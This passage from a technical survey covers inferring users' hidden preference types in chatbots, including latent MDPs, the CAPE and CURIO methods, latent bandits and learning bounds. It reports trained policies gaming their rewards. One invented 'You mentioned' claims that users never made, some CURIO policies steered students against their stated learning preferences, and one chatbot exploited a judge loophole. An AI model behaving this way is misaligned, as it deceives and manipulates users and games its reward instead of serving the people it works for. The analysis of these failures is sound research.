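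The system can also decide during the conversation when to stop asking questions. The table includes rules for stopping once one length leads by two or three picks. In the last column, the system gives ten answers after the questions, all of which depend on the user's type.

| Rule | Probability of the right type | Average number of questions | Value with one answer to give | Value with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
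| Answer at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Ask once | 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 | 7.90 |
| Ask three times | 0.896 | 3 | 0.60 | 8.66 |
| Ask until one length leads by two | 0.94 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 9.12 |
| Ask until one length leads by three | 0.985 | 4.8 | 0.50 | 9.36 |

When the system has ten answers to give, a wrong guess about the user's type affects all ten, while the penalty for each question stays the same, so it should be much more certain before it stops asking. If it had only one answer to give, the penalty per question would have to fall below about 0.07 for waiting for a lead of two to be better than asking once.

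Instead of asking, the assistant can hedge by giving a short answer with an optional longer explanation. If this response is worth 0.7 to both types, it does exactly as well as one question followed by a plain answer, and the user doesn't have to answer a question.

### Choosing the question

A real assistant could ask about many things, and the usual way to rank the candidates is expected information gain. Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

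H(b) = −Σₘ b(m) · log₂ b(m)

It is 1 bit when two types are equally likely and 0 when the type is certain. The information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the reply:

gain = H(b) − Σ_v P(v) · H(b after reply v)

If the belief starts at 0.5, the answer to the question about length moves it to 0.8 or 0.2. Either answer reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28 bits. If type 1 users want a formal tone with probability 0.55 and type 2 users with probability 0.45, a question about tone gains less than 0.01 bits.

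Uncertainty sampling is a simpler rule that selects the question whose reply is hardest to predict. It ranks these two questions equally because half of all users give each reply to both. It would also rank equally a question on which users of each type split evenly, such as whether they prefer tea to coffee, even though the reply provides no information about the user's type.

Information gain can be used to rank questions but not to decide when to stop asking them. After a user picks the short response once, a second question about length still gains 0.18 bits, even though, by the calculation above, it is worth nothing when the system has only one answer to give.

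### Bayesian adaptive questioning

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, apply this to users about whom the system knows nothing. Their method, CAPE, describes a user by a profile, which lists criteria such as amount of detail or use of analogies and the level the user wants on each. Most users are indifferent to most criteria. The paper calls the problem a POMDP whose hidden state is the profile. Since the profile doesn't change between questions, the problem is also a latent MDP, with one candidate MDP per possible profile.

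**Offline**, the developer collects complete profiles from many people and learns how the criteria go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. One version of the model is a mixture of user types, with the belief update derived above. The main results use a Bayesian linear regression, which did better than the mixture on every dataset. It predicts each criterion from two inputs for each of the other 14: whether the system has asked about it, and what the user replied. This takes 29 parameters per criterion and about 12,000 in total, whereas the language models in the comparison have 8 billion.

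**Online**, the system doesn't retrain anything. For each new user it goes through these steps:

1. Start from what is typical of the population for this task.
2. Score every criterion it hasn't asked about, by information gain or by uncertainty.
3. Ask about a high-scoring one and record the level the user gives.
4. Update the predictions for all the other criteria.
5. After five questions, predict the whole profile, including criteria it never asked about, and pass it to a language model that writes the answer.

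With the regression, the gain in step 2 is the expected fall in the variance of the predictions for the remaining criteria. In one of the paper's examples, the question is why somebody might walk to work instead of driving. The follow-up is about formal definitions if the user strongly rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if the user welcomes it.

The test used four sets of problems in medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense, with 50 simulated users per problem. Each user cared about two to four criteria on average. The score is 0 for an answer written without information about the user and 100 for one written from the complete true profile. GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the answers.

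| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| CollabLLM, trained for interaction in general | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the final score | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

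The paper emphasises the comparison with reinforcement learning, which averages 68.5 to CAPE's 80.8. The population average is a stronger baseline. It scores 75.5 without asking users any questions, so CAPE's five questions per user add only about five points.

It also explains CAPE's most striking result. On social reasoning and common sense, CAPE did better after one question than the reinforcement-learning policy did after 15. CAPE starts from the population average, which is already 11 and 17 points ahead of that policy on those two datasets.

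The choice of questions contributed very little. On the judge's scale of 1 to 5, random questions scored 0.01 below the best adaptive rule on every dataset, no more than the variation between repeated trials. Five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones, so choosing well saved about one question over the whole budget. The learned correlations mattered much more, because without them the score hardly rose above the population average however many questions the system asked. Because few criteria matter to any one user, even a good question often gets the reply "no strong preference", and the system has to infer what it can from that reply.

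For the same reason, CAPE's adaptivity is weak evidence of quality. When two users gave different replies, CAPE changed its next question in 39 to 62% of cases, compared with 0 to 28% for the reinforcement-learning policy. CollabLLM changed its question in 28 to 44% of cases and still scored below 27, because its questions were generic.

Bose and colleagues attribute the weakness of reinforcement learning to its feedback. A policy that learns only from the final score has to work out which of its five questions helped, and with 20 criteria there are over a million possible sequences of five. They conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of questions, whereas the data needed to learn the correlations doesn't depend on it. A blind search would have to try all these sequences, but a policy may need less data because it can apply what it learns from one sequence to similar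 ones. CAPE, however, needs complete profiles, which real people would have to supply by answering a question on every criterion.

The simulated users were passive. A separate policy, trained with users who elaborated on their answers, learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never mentioned. The simulated users accepted these false claims, but real users might object. Real users would also be less consistent than any of the simulated ones.

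### Learning from answers instead of questions

Many users won't tolerate a questionnaire before every task. With latent-bandit methods, the system instead answers straight away and learns from how well the user receives the answer. Hong and colleagues give two algorithms for the case where each type's rewards are known and the system receives a reward after every answer.

The first, mUCB, is optimistic. It keeps a list of types that are still consistent with the rewards so far, finds the type and action on that list with the highest predicted reward, and takes that action. For each type s, it counts the rounds N(s) in which it acted on s and adds up the shortfall G(s), the predicted rewards minus the actual ones. It drops the type from consideration when

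G(s) > σ · √(6 · N(s) · log n)

where n is the number of rounds and σ measures the noise in the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5.

This rule is very cautious. Suppose the running example lasts 20 rounds, the user is type 2, and the system starts by assuming type 1. Each short answer has a predicted reward of 0.8 and an average actual reward of 0.2, so the shortfall grows by about 0.6 per round and crosses the threshold after about 13 rounds. By contrast, Bayes' rule would put the probability of type 1 at 0.06 after two failures.

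In each round, the second algorithm, mTS, draws a type at random with the probabilities in the current belief, gives that type's best answer, and updates the belief using the reward. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to explore in bandit problems, applied to types instead of actions. At a belief of 0.8, the system gives the short answer 80% of the time.

In the plain running example, this randomness is wasteful. Short and long answers are equally informative about the user's type, so the system loses nothing by always giving the one that currently looks better. Sampling helps when the answer that looks best gives no information about the type. Suppose there is also a medium answer that earns 0.6 from both types. At a belief of 0.5, a short or long answer earns only 0.5 on average, so a greedy system gives the medium answer, learns nothing from the reward, and repeats it forever. Sampling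 never gives the medium answer, because it isn't best for either type. It starts with a short or long answer and soon learns which the user prefers.

| Number of answers | Medium every time | Thompson sampling | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 1.89 |

The best plan for three answers starts with a short or long one, uses the first reward to choose the length of the second, and gives a medium answer third if the first two rewards conflict. Thompson sampling does not overtake the greedy system until the fourth answer. It ignores how much of the conversation is left, so in short conversations it can explore when too few answers remain to benefit from what it learns.

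The guarantees for both algorithms are too weak to be of much use for conversations of this length. With M types, the total regret is at most 3M + 2σ√(6Mn log n). For two types and 20 rounds, this bound is about 33, but the regret in the running example can't exceed 0.6 per round, or 12 in total.

If the fitted rewards are wrong by up to ε, a version of the optimistic algorithm allows for the error, and its bound grows by 2ε per round plus a term for the chance that the error is larger than ε. Reducing these additions takes better data about past users, not more rounds. A version of the sampling algorithm randomly draws both the reward model and the type, so that it keeps exploring while either is uncertain.

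Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025) point out in *Latent Preference Bandits* that a developer could ignore the types' rewards, keep only the actions that are best for at least one type, and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on those. The worst-case regret would grow no faster than in the bound of Hong and colleagues. mTS does much better than this in experiments, so the bound leaves out most of the benefit of knowing each type's rewards. When the rewards of every action differ between types, a system that knows those rewards can keep its total regret below a fixed limit, however long the interaction lasts.

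Their own method is for people who share preferences but use a rating scale differently. A user type specifies only the order of the actions, from best to worst. For each type, the algorithm finds the average ratings that best fit the user's actual ratings while keeping to that type's order. Types with a better fit get a higher probability, and the system then samples a type as mTS does.

Suppose a user rates a short answer 3 and a long one 5, and the noise in the ratings has a variance of 1. Type 2, which prefers long answers, fits these ratings perfectly. Type 1 requires the short answer to score at least as high as the long one, so its closest fit is 4 for both. The belief in type 2 is then 0.73. A harsher user who gives 1 and 3 produces the same belief, whereas a model with fixed rewards might treat the lower scores as a difference in taste.

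This method learns more slowly because a single rating fits every order perfectly, so the system learns nothing about the user's type until it has tried two different actions. In Mwai and colleagues' experiments, the method was competitive with ordinary latent bandits when everyone used the same rating scale and outperformed them when people used different scales.

### CURIO: a reward for learning about the user

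Latent bandits still need a reward after every answer, and CAPE needs a fixed list of questions. A chatbot in open conversation has neither. It can phrase a question in any way or learn from a passing remark, and the information may not become useful until several turns later.

CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective) trains a chatbot to infer a new user's type during a conversation. Wan and colleagues model the conversation as what they call a user-conditioned POMDP, a latent MDP in which the user's replies and the reward depend on the user type u. The next state has probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, u). In practice, the reward R(s, a | u) arrives only at the end of the conversation.

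This training gives a chatbot an incentive to ask questions, which a VPL policy lacks because it receives the hidden user vector as an input. The incentive is weak because the reward covers the conversation as a whole, so a question in the second turn that leads to a good recommendation in the sixth gets no separate credit. Wan and colleagues add that when one group of users dominates the data, a policy can score well by serving that group without learning about the others.

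Their remedy is to give the policy a bonus after every turn for improving the belief about the user's type. Training involves four language models. The policy is the chatbot being trained, a second model plays the user, and a third scores the finished conversation. The fourth, the user model, reads the conversation after each reply and outputs a probability for every type. Depending on the task, developers can train this model or prompt an existing one.

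The bonus comes in several forms. Two of them compare the belief before and after the turn:

accuracy bonus = log b_{t+1}(u) − log b_t(u)

entropy bonus = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1})

The accuracy bonus is positive when the user model gives the true type a higher probability than before. Another version of this bonus leaves out the logarithm. The entropy bonus is positive when the user model becomes more certain about the user's type, even if it is wrong.

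The two bonuses differ on average only because a real user model makes mistakes. If it applied Bayes' rule perfectly, both would average to the information gain described earlier. In the running example, the first choice raises the natural log of the model's belief in the true type by 0.47 with probability 0.8 and lowers it by 0.92 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

### Why the bonus need not change the best policy

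An extra reward can easily teach the wrong thing. A chatbot paid for learning about users might interrogate them and never get round to helping. Potential-based reward shaping, an older technique from reinforcement learning, avoids this by paying only for changes in some function Φ of the state:

F_t = γ · Φ(s_{t+1}, u) − Φ(s_t, u)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When we add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of H steps, every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

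F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(H−1)F_{H−1} = γ^H · Φ(s_H, u) − Φ(s₀, u)

If Φ is zero once the conversation has ended, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀, u). The policy doesn't affect the user's type or the state before its first message, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's expected return and doesn't change which policy is best.

For the accuracy bonus, Φ is the log of the belief in the true type, with γ = 1. If a type 1 user picks short, short and long, the bonuses are 0.47, 0.16 and −0.16. When the conversation ends, Φ moves from log 0.8 to zero, which adds 0.22 and brings the total to 0.69. Any other sequence of picks gives the same total. The bonus changes the timing, because a useful question earns its credit at once. Wan and colleagues hypothesise that this helps by making learning easier, but they do not claim that the theorem guarantees it.

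Without the final adjustment, the bonuses add up to the improvement in the belief over the whole conversation, so a policy could earn more reward by finding out more than the task requires. This changes the objective, though the change may be acceptable.

### What the trained chatbots did

In the first experiment, a health adviser chatbot talked to a simulated user for several turns and then recommended an exercise strategy. It earned a reward only if it recommended the one correct strategy, which was determined by the user's profile. The initial model succeeded in 54% of conversations. Ordinary multi-turn RLHF raised this to 68.5%, and the best version of CURIO reached 87.5%, with 60% fewer failures than ordinary multi-turn RLHF.

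The ordinary method also had trouble with users it hadn't seen in training. Wan and colleagues suspect that it memorised links between superficial details and strategies, whereas CURIO learned to ask questions that distinguish user types. Their final paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025, therefore emphasises users without a long history.

This task is the most favourable one possible, since it consists almost entirely of finding out the type. The second experiment used simulated lessons, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student who learns best in a particular style, such as through stories or hands-on work. Personalisation helps here, but the quality of a lesson also depends on many other things. Gemini compared pairs of lessons from different policies, once for how well they suited the student and once for overall quality.

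All the accuracy bonuses made lessons significantly better suited to the student, but some made the conversation worse. The potential-based bonuses reduced conversation quality less, and the bonus for the change in log accuracy improved it, with ratings significantly above those for both ordinary RLHF and the other bonuses. The form of the bonus therefore mattered in practice as well as in theory. These results rest on one language model's judgements of conversations between two others.

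### How a policy can exploit the bonus

In theory, a bonus that isn't potential-based can reward a chatbot for prolonging the conversation. If the bonus at each turn equalled the system's belief in the user's true type, rather than the change in that belief, holding a belief of 0.9 would earn 4.5 over five turns and 9 over ten. The system would learn nothing from the extra five turns, and they would take up the user's time. A potential-based bonus would be zero for those turns.

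In the experiments, some CURIO policies pushed users towards a type. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". With entropy-based bonuses, the teacher did very well with one kind of student and badly with the other. When a student said they preferred stories, the teacher would insist on hands-on exercises.

An entropy bonus can reward a model for becoming confident in the wrong user type. Suppose the probability the model assigns to a student preferring hands-on learning rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The entropy bonus is 0.49 whether or not the student has that preference. The accuracy bonus is 0.64 if the student does prefer hands-on learning and −2.30 if the student prefers stories.

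In an exact belief update, the system's own messages cancel out, so a teacher couldn't gain anything by insisting. A language model that reads the whole transcript doesn't necessarily work that way. If most of the lesson is about hands-on exercises, the model may assign a higher probability to the student liking them, and the policy can then raise the user model's confidence without learning anything about the student. The derivation suggests one remedy, which is to check how far the belief moves when the teacher's messages change and the student's stay the same.

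Potential-based shaping doesn't rule this out. In theory, rewarding the drop in entropy doesn't change the best policy, because the drop is a change in a function of the conversation. But training may settle on a much worse policy, which the shaping theorem doesn't cover.

The chatbot trained with the ordinary method also exploited a loophole in the reward. When the model scoring the lessons didn't know the student's type, the chatbot drifted to a style that Wan and colleagues describe as "role-playing video", which matched none of the students' real learning styles but scored highly with all of them. A bonus for learning about the user can't fix a final reward that doesn't depend on the user's type.

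The accuracy bonus solves the steering problem by using the true user type at every turn of training. After training, the chatbot needs neither the type label nor the bonus. Labels are easy to get for simulated users, because the developer specifies their types in advance. To train on real conversations, a developer would need another source of labels, perhaps a questionnaire, a model fitted to the same person's other choices, or users who reveal their type after the conversation. Wrong labels would teach the chatbot to steer towards the wrong type, and a user whose wishes change during the conversation has no single correct label.

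## How many conversations and turns are needed

To recognise a new user's type, a system needs a model of the types learned from earlier users. The theory of latent MDPs therefore deals with two separate quantities. The first is the number of episodes (conversations with different users) needed to learn the types and how to serve them. The second is the number of turns then needed to recognise one user's type. A developer can get more conversations by waiting, but has little control over how long each user stays.

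Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Learning means finding a policy whose expected total reward per episode is within ε of the best possible. The bounds for low-rank reward models were stated in terms of the number of users and labels in an existing dataset. In the results below, the learner starts without data and chooses its own actions, so it also has to explore.

### A hidden sequence of actions

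Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that some latent MDPs take at least on the order of (SA/M)^M/ε² episodes to learn. Their proof uses a problem in which one sequence of actions earns a reward and all the others look exactly alike.

In the two-type construction, a chatbot has ten possible answers on each of two turns, and half of the users belong to each type. After the first turn, type 1 users stay only if they got answer 7, while type 2 users stay only if they got a different answer. The only reward is for giving type 1 users answer 3 on the second turn.

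Half of the users leave after the first turn, whichever answer they got. The system doesn't know the type of those who left, so it can't detect that answer 7 is special. It has to try up to 100 pairs of answers to find 7 followed by 3. With three types and three turns, a third of the original users leave after each of the first two turns, regardless of the answers, and there are 1,000 sequences to try. With M types, M turns and A possible answers per turn, there are A^M sequences.

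The bound depends on the number of states because a branching series of states can turn a few actions per state into about SA/M distinct choices at each stage. The factor 1/ε² comes from noise. If the right sequence only raises one type's probability of a reward from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε, the system has to try each sequence many times to detect the increase. Without that factor, and with SA = 80, the bound is 1,600 episodes for two types, 160,000 for four and 100 million for eight.

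Real users are unlikely to mask one another's reactions this neatly. But the theorem means that no algorithm can learn every latent MDP efficiently when M, the number of user types, is large, so any efficient method needs either few types or a further assumption.

For types whose reactions are deterministic, Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about H(SA)^M episodes, times a polynomial in M. The number of conversations therefore grows exponentially with the number of types, M, but only linearly with the length of the conversation, H. Whenever the remaining types would react differently to the same history and action, the observed reaction rules out at least one of them. After at most M − 1 such reactions, only one type is left, and the rest of the conversation is an ordinary MDP.

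### Learning the type after the conversation

The number of conversations needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of turns if the system learns each user's type at the end of the conversation. In the three-type example, it can then look at type 1 users separately and find the right answer for each turn in order. This takes at most 30 conversations with type 1 users, or about 90 across all three types, instead of a search through 1,000 sequences.

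The general algorithm of Kwon and colleagues keeps separate counts for each type, recording how often each action in each state led to each next state and reward. It adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried with that type, plans a policy for the resulting latent MDP, runs the policy for one episode and updates the counts. Over K episodes, its regret is at most of order

HS√(MAN), where N = HK is the total number of actions

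Dividing the total regret by K, the number of episodes, gives an average regret per episode of order √(H³S²MA/K). Doubling the number of types therefore doubles the number of episodes needed for a given average regret, and halving the average regret takes four times as many episodes.

The system still has to infer the type during each conversation, because the label comes too late to help that user. The theorem also assumes that every label is correct, which a questionnaire at the end of the conversation can't ensure.

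### Inferring the type after the conversation

Without labels, the system can use its final belief about the user. This works if the conversation was long enough to make the belief nearly certain, which requires the types to behave differently. A latent MDP is strongly separated if, for every action in every state, the outcome distributions of any two types differ by at least δ in total variation distance. For yes-or-no choices, this distance is the difference between the two types' probabilities of a yes, so δ = 0.6 in the running example.

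The algorithm then adds each observation to every type's counts, weighted by the final belief in that type. This is an online version of EM. Kwon and colleagues prove that its regret is of the same order as with true labels if the horizon is at least of order 1/δ⁴, times logarithmic factors, and the algorithm starts from a good estimate of every type.

The second condition is very strict. With 15 states and δ = 0.25, the proof requires the absolute errors in each estimated probability distribution to add up to no more than about 0.0001. (Kwon and colleagues measure separation by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.) The constants in the proof are probably much stricter than practice requires, but a good starting estimate is still necessary.

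Their simulations show this on random problems with seven types, 15 states, three actions and 30 steps per episode. The algorithm learned the optimal policy when the true type was revealed after each episode. When it had to infer the types from a random start, it settled on a wrong model and a worse policy. From a good start, it did as well as with the true types. With weaker separation or shorter episodes, the estimated probabilities converged more slowly, but the policy still improved steadily.

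Kwon and colleagues also propose a method for finding a good starting point without labels. It first learns to predict short sequences of future observations, without reference to types, and then groups longer episodes by what these predictions imply. In a test with three types, seven states and two actions, the method used a million episodes of four steps and 5,000 episodes of 20 to 80 steps. It failed when δ was below 0.1. A popular chatbot has a million conversations to learn from, but a conversation has far more than seven states, so a developer would do better to start from types fitted to linked labels, as EM-DPO does.

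### When only the rewards differ

In a reward-mixing MDP, the system can learn the shared transitions from all users' conversations. In a second paper from 2021, Kwon and colleagues studied the case of two equally common user types. Their algorithm needs on the order of S²A² episodes, times factors that depend on H and ε. They also proved that some problems need at least S²A²/ε² episodes.

The square comes from pairs of actions, because the types can be inferred from the correlation between two rewards in the same conversation but not from the average reward of one action. In the running example, short and long answers each earn a reward half the time. Two short answers to the same user both earn a reward with probability 0.34, which is 0.09 more than the 0.25 expected if the rewards were independent. For a short and a long answer, the probability is 0.16, which is 0.09 less than 0.25.

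For two equally common types, this excess is the product of two numbers, one per action. Each number is half the difference between the two types' reward probabilities for that action. Here 0.09 = 0.3 · 0.3 and −0.09 = 0.3 · (−0.3). For short answers, the reward probabilities are therefore 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for one type and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for the other, and for long answers they are reversed.

More types require correlations among more rewards. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, extended the method to any M. Their algorithm needs about

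(SA)^d / ε² episodes, where d = min(2M − 1, H)

times a polynomial in H and the number of possible reward values, itself raised to a power that grows with d. The exponent 2M − 1 is the same as the number of linked labels that identify M types from yes-or-no answers. With two equally common types, the correlations among three rewards follow from those between two, so the exponent falls from 3 to 2.

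| Types | Exponent | (SA)^d when SA = 2 | (SA)^d when SA = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, equally common | 2 | 4 | 6,400 |
| 2, any weights | 3 | 8 | 512,000 |
| 4 | 7 | 128 | 21 trillion |

The first column of results is for a problem as small as the running example, with one state and two answer lengths. The exponent matters little there, but with 80 state-action combinations, the guarantee requires an impractical amount of data even for four types.

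A better algorithm might have a smaller exponent, but it can't avoid rapid growth in M. Kwon and colleagues construct problems that need at least (SA)^(c√M)/ε² episodes for some constant c. These problems again have one correct sequence of actions, whose length d grows in proportion to √M. The rewards for any part of the sequence look like independent coin flips, and only the full sequence shows a correlation. However, the proof covers only values of ε up to (2d)^(−2d), which is 10⁻¹⁰ when d = 5. The result therefore shows how the difficulty grows with M, but it isn't much of an obstacle for a developer who has a handful of types and wants reasonable accuracy.

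Consistent users are easier to learn about. If each type's reward for an action is deterministic, the required exponent grows only with log M. This case roughly describes people who pick short answers every time, but not people who pick them 80% of the time.

### A good policy without knowing the types

The 2022 algorithm doesn't need to identify the types. Some pairs of actions can't occur in the same conversation. For example, a tutor can't give both a hint and the full solution as the first reply to the same exercise. The correlation between the rewards of two such actions can't be estimated, so several different sets of types may fit the data equally well. But that correlation can't affect any conversation either, because the two actions never occur together. The algorithm finds any model that matches the correlations it could estimate and returns the best policy for that model.

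Aiming only for a good policy also saves data. The number of episodes has to grow as 1/ε⁴ to recover two types to within ε, but only as 1/ε² to find a policy within ε of the best. At ε = 0.1, these factors are 10,000 and 100. A developer who wants to describe the user groups to colleagues therefore needs far more data than one who only wants to give good answers. Computing time may limit both, because searching for a model that matches all the correlations can take time exponential in SA.

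This approach fails when the user types also reply differently. Suppose patient users are more likely to answer clarifying questions. The conversations that reach a third question then contain mostly patient users, and a chatbot with a different style of questioning would have a different mix of users at that point. Neither mix is known, so the correlations from the two sets of conversations can't be combined.

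Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, gave the first efficient algorithm for this general case without any separation between types. It requires a fixed number of types and conversations of more than 2M turns, and works as follows:

1. Keep every model that fits the data reasonably well.
2. Look for a policy without memory about which two of these models make clearly different predictions.
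3. Run combinations of this policy and the ones tested earlier, switching between them at up to 2M − 1 points in the conversation and sometimes acting at random at those points.
4. Discard the models that no longer fit, and repeat.
5. When the remaining models agree about all policies without memory, return the best policy of any of them.

The last step is safe because close agreement about policies without memory implies looser agreement about policies that use the whole history. There are far fewer policies without memory to check.

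"Tractable" in the title means that the number of episodes doesn't grow exponentially with H, but the number is still enormous. The bound contains the factor (M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)^(2M−1), so for two types it grows as S¹⁸A¹²H²¹. With ten turns, H²¹ alone is 10²¹. By comparison, existing general methods need on the order of A^H episodes, which is 10¹⁰ for ten kinds of answer and ten turns. Kwon and colleagues have settled what is possible in principle for long episodes, but their bound doesn't help plan a product with short ones.

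### How many turns it takes to recognise a type

For strongly separated types, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, found that the critical length of an episode is of order

H ≈ log(M/ε) / δ²

With about this many turns, a system that knows the M models can pick the most probable type and be wrong with probability at most ε. The formula omits a constant factor, and the table's values omit it too. The table uses natural logarithms and ε = 0.05.

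| Number of types | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 23 | 92 |
| 4 | 12 | 27 | 110 |
| 8 | 14 | 32 | 127 |

The number of turns needed depends much more on the separation δ between types than on the number of types. In the running example, the expected number of short picks after H turns differs between the types by 0.6H, while random variation grows only as √H. In general, the difference takes on the order of 1/δ² turns to stand out from the variation. After that, the probability of error falls exponentially with more turns, so the number of turns needed grows only logarithmically with the number of types and with the inverse of the allowed error probability.

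An exact calculation gives fewer turns than the formula. In the running example, the majority of five choices identifies the type with probability 0.94 and the majority of seven with probability 0.97, so seven turns are enough for an error of 0.05, compared with 10 in the table. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it takes about 65 turns instead of 92. The error bound that Chen and colleagues prove, M · e^(−δ²(H−1)/2), is looser and requires 22 turns for the running example.

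M and δ aren't independent, because strong separation requires every action to distinguish every pair of types. If the user only answers yes or no, each type has a single probability of answering yes to each action, and eight such probabilities can't all be more than 1/7 apart. With δ = 1/7, the formula gives about 249 turns. The table's entry of 127 turns is possible only if users can react in more than two ways.

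### Why short episodes make learning hard

The same threshold limits learning. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn every strongly separated latent MDP from a polynomial number of episodes only if the episodes last at least a constant times log(M/ε)/δ² turns. The proof applies to small δ, small ε and large M, so it doesn't show that two types with δ = 0.6 need ten turns.

The proof takes a latent MDP that is hard to learn and modifies it to satisfy the separation condition. In a chatbot, users with the same preference would write in many different styles, and each combination of preference and style would count as a type. The styles differ enough to separate the types, but they are distributed so that, in any conversation shorter than the threshold, style provides almost no information about preference. The preferences are therefore as hard to learn as before.

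PB-GRPO's simulation has the first half of this structure, with 128 types for 32 preferences. At the same δ and ε = 0.05, using 128 types instead of 32 raises the threshold by only about a fifth. The greater danger is that adding types brings some of them closer together, which reduces δ.

If episodes are long enough, about M²S⁴A²H⁴/ε² of them suffice, and the algorithm needs no initial estimate. It keeps the models that fit the data well and repeatedly follows the one that predicts the highest reward, as long as that model would also let it recognise the type. The required length is

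H ≥ (10 · log(MS/(εδ)) + C) / δ²

for some constant C. For the running example, we can include the latest reward in the state, which gives S = 2. The first term then comes to 136 turns, although seven turns are enough to recognise a user once the model is known. The number of episodes is just as far from practical, since H⁴ alone is then over 300 million.

Some of this gap comes from loose constants, but learning also needs longer conversations than recognition does. The proof divides each episode into two parts, the first long enough to recognise the type and the second long enough to tell the types apart again. Chen and colleagues show that this extra length is unavoidable when N turns always reveal the type with certainty. Efficient learning is then possible with episodes of 2N turns, but not with noticeably shorter ones. If recognition takes 20 turns and conversations last 30, some problems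 with ten types require on the order of A⁹ episodes.

### Turns that reveal nothing

Strong separation is unrealistic for conversations. A user who asks for the boiling point of water wants the same answer whatever their type. If the types react identically to just one action in one state, then δ = 0 and the formula gives an infinite number of turns, even if all other turns are informative.

Chen and colleagues therefore also define separation under a policy, which compares whole conversations instead of single turns. For two types, let P₁(h) and P₂(h) be the probabilities of the history h when the system follows the policy. The measure is the Bhattacharyya divergence:

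D = −log Σ √(P₁(h) · P₂(h)), summing over all histories h

The divergence between two types is zero if they produce every history with the same probability, and it grows as their conversations become easier to distinguish. If there are M types and D is the smallest divergence between any two of them, the probability of picking the wrong type is at most M · e^(−D).

In the running example, each choice between a short and a long answer adds −log(2√(0.8 · 0.2)), or 0.22, to D. A question about the boiling point of water adds nothing. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, D has to reach log 40, or 3.69, which takes 17 informative turns. If only one turn in three is informative, the conversation has to last 51 turns.

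This definition is also useful when there are many types. Suppose three independent yes-or-no tastes, for length, tone and examples, define eight types, and users answer in line with each taste with probability 0.8. A question about length can't separate two types that differ only in tone, so strong separation fails. But a policy that asks about each taste in turn separates all eight types. Asking eleven questions about each taste, 33 in total, identifies all three tastes with probability 0.97.

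The simplest learning guarantee requires every policy to separate the types. This requirement fails if the system can always give a medium-length answer that gets the same reward from every type, because the system then learns nothing about which type it is serving. Chen and colleagues also give a weaker condition, under which only the best policy has to separate the types. However, the developer must also know another policy that separates them, such as one that deliberately asks about length, and a mixture of types must not look like a single type under that policy. The number of episodes then grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

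Even the best policy may not separate the user types, for example if it gives only medium answers. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, but there is also little reason to infer the user's type.

### Planning with known types

Once the system has learned the M models, it must still compute a policy. Exact planning is intractable in the worst case, and strong separation doesn't make it easy. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can approximate the best achievable reward in time polynomial in M, S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ unless P = NP.

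They do give a simple method, which plans for every possible history up to the point where the type is recognisable, then follows the best policy for the most probable type. Its running time is about (SA)^(2·log(M/ε)/δ²), with the recognition threshold in the exponent. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, but many problems are easier. In the running example, only the lead of one length over the other matters, so the system needs to plan for only a few dozen situations in a conversation of 20 turns.

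*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies latent MDPs under the name "multi-environment MDPs" with a prior. It covers goals such as eventually reaching a winning state, with no limit on the number of turns. In one example, a player draws cards from a deck in which one kind of card is twice as common as the other, and must guess which kind is more common. If draws are free, the player can bring the probability of a correct guess as close to 1 as desired. Deciding whether this is possible in a given model takes polynomial time if the number of candidate environments is fixed, but is PSPACE-complete if it isn't.

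Bordais and Raskin also prove that changing the mixing weights changes the best achievable probability of success by at most the total variation distance between the old and new weights. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the developer estimates 0.6 and 0.4, the predicted best probability is off by at most 0.1. Rough estimates of how common each type is may therefore be good enough if the models of the types are accurate.

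A developer may prefer to protect the worst-served type, as the min–max rule for EM-DPO does. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study how to maximise the lowest expected reward over all candidates. For a finite horizon, this problem is PSPACE-complete even if the state is fully visible. It becomes NP-complete, which is probably easier, if all transitions and observations are deterministic. Restricting the system to policies that use only the current state and the turn number doesn't make the problem tractable.

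### What carries over to language models

Bounds that contain the number of states S or actions A are meaningless for conversations, because both numbers are too large. Every distinct conversation is a separate state and every possible response is an action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 pieces.

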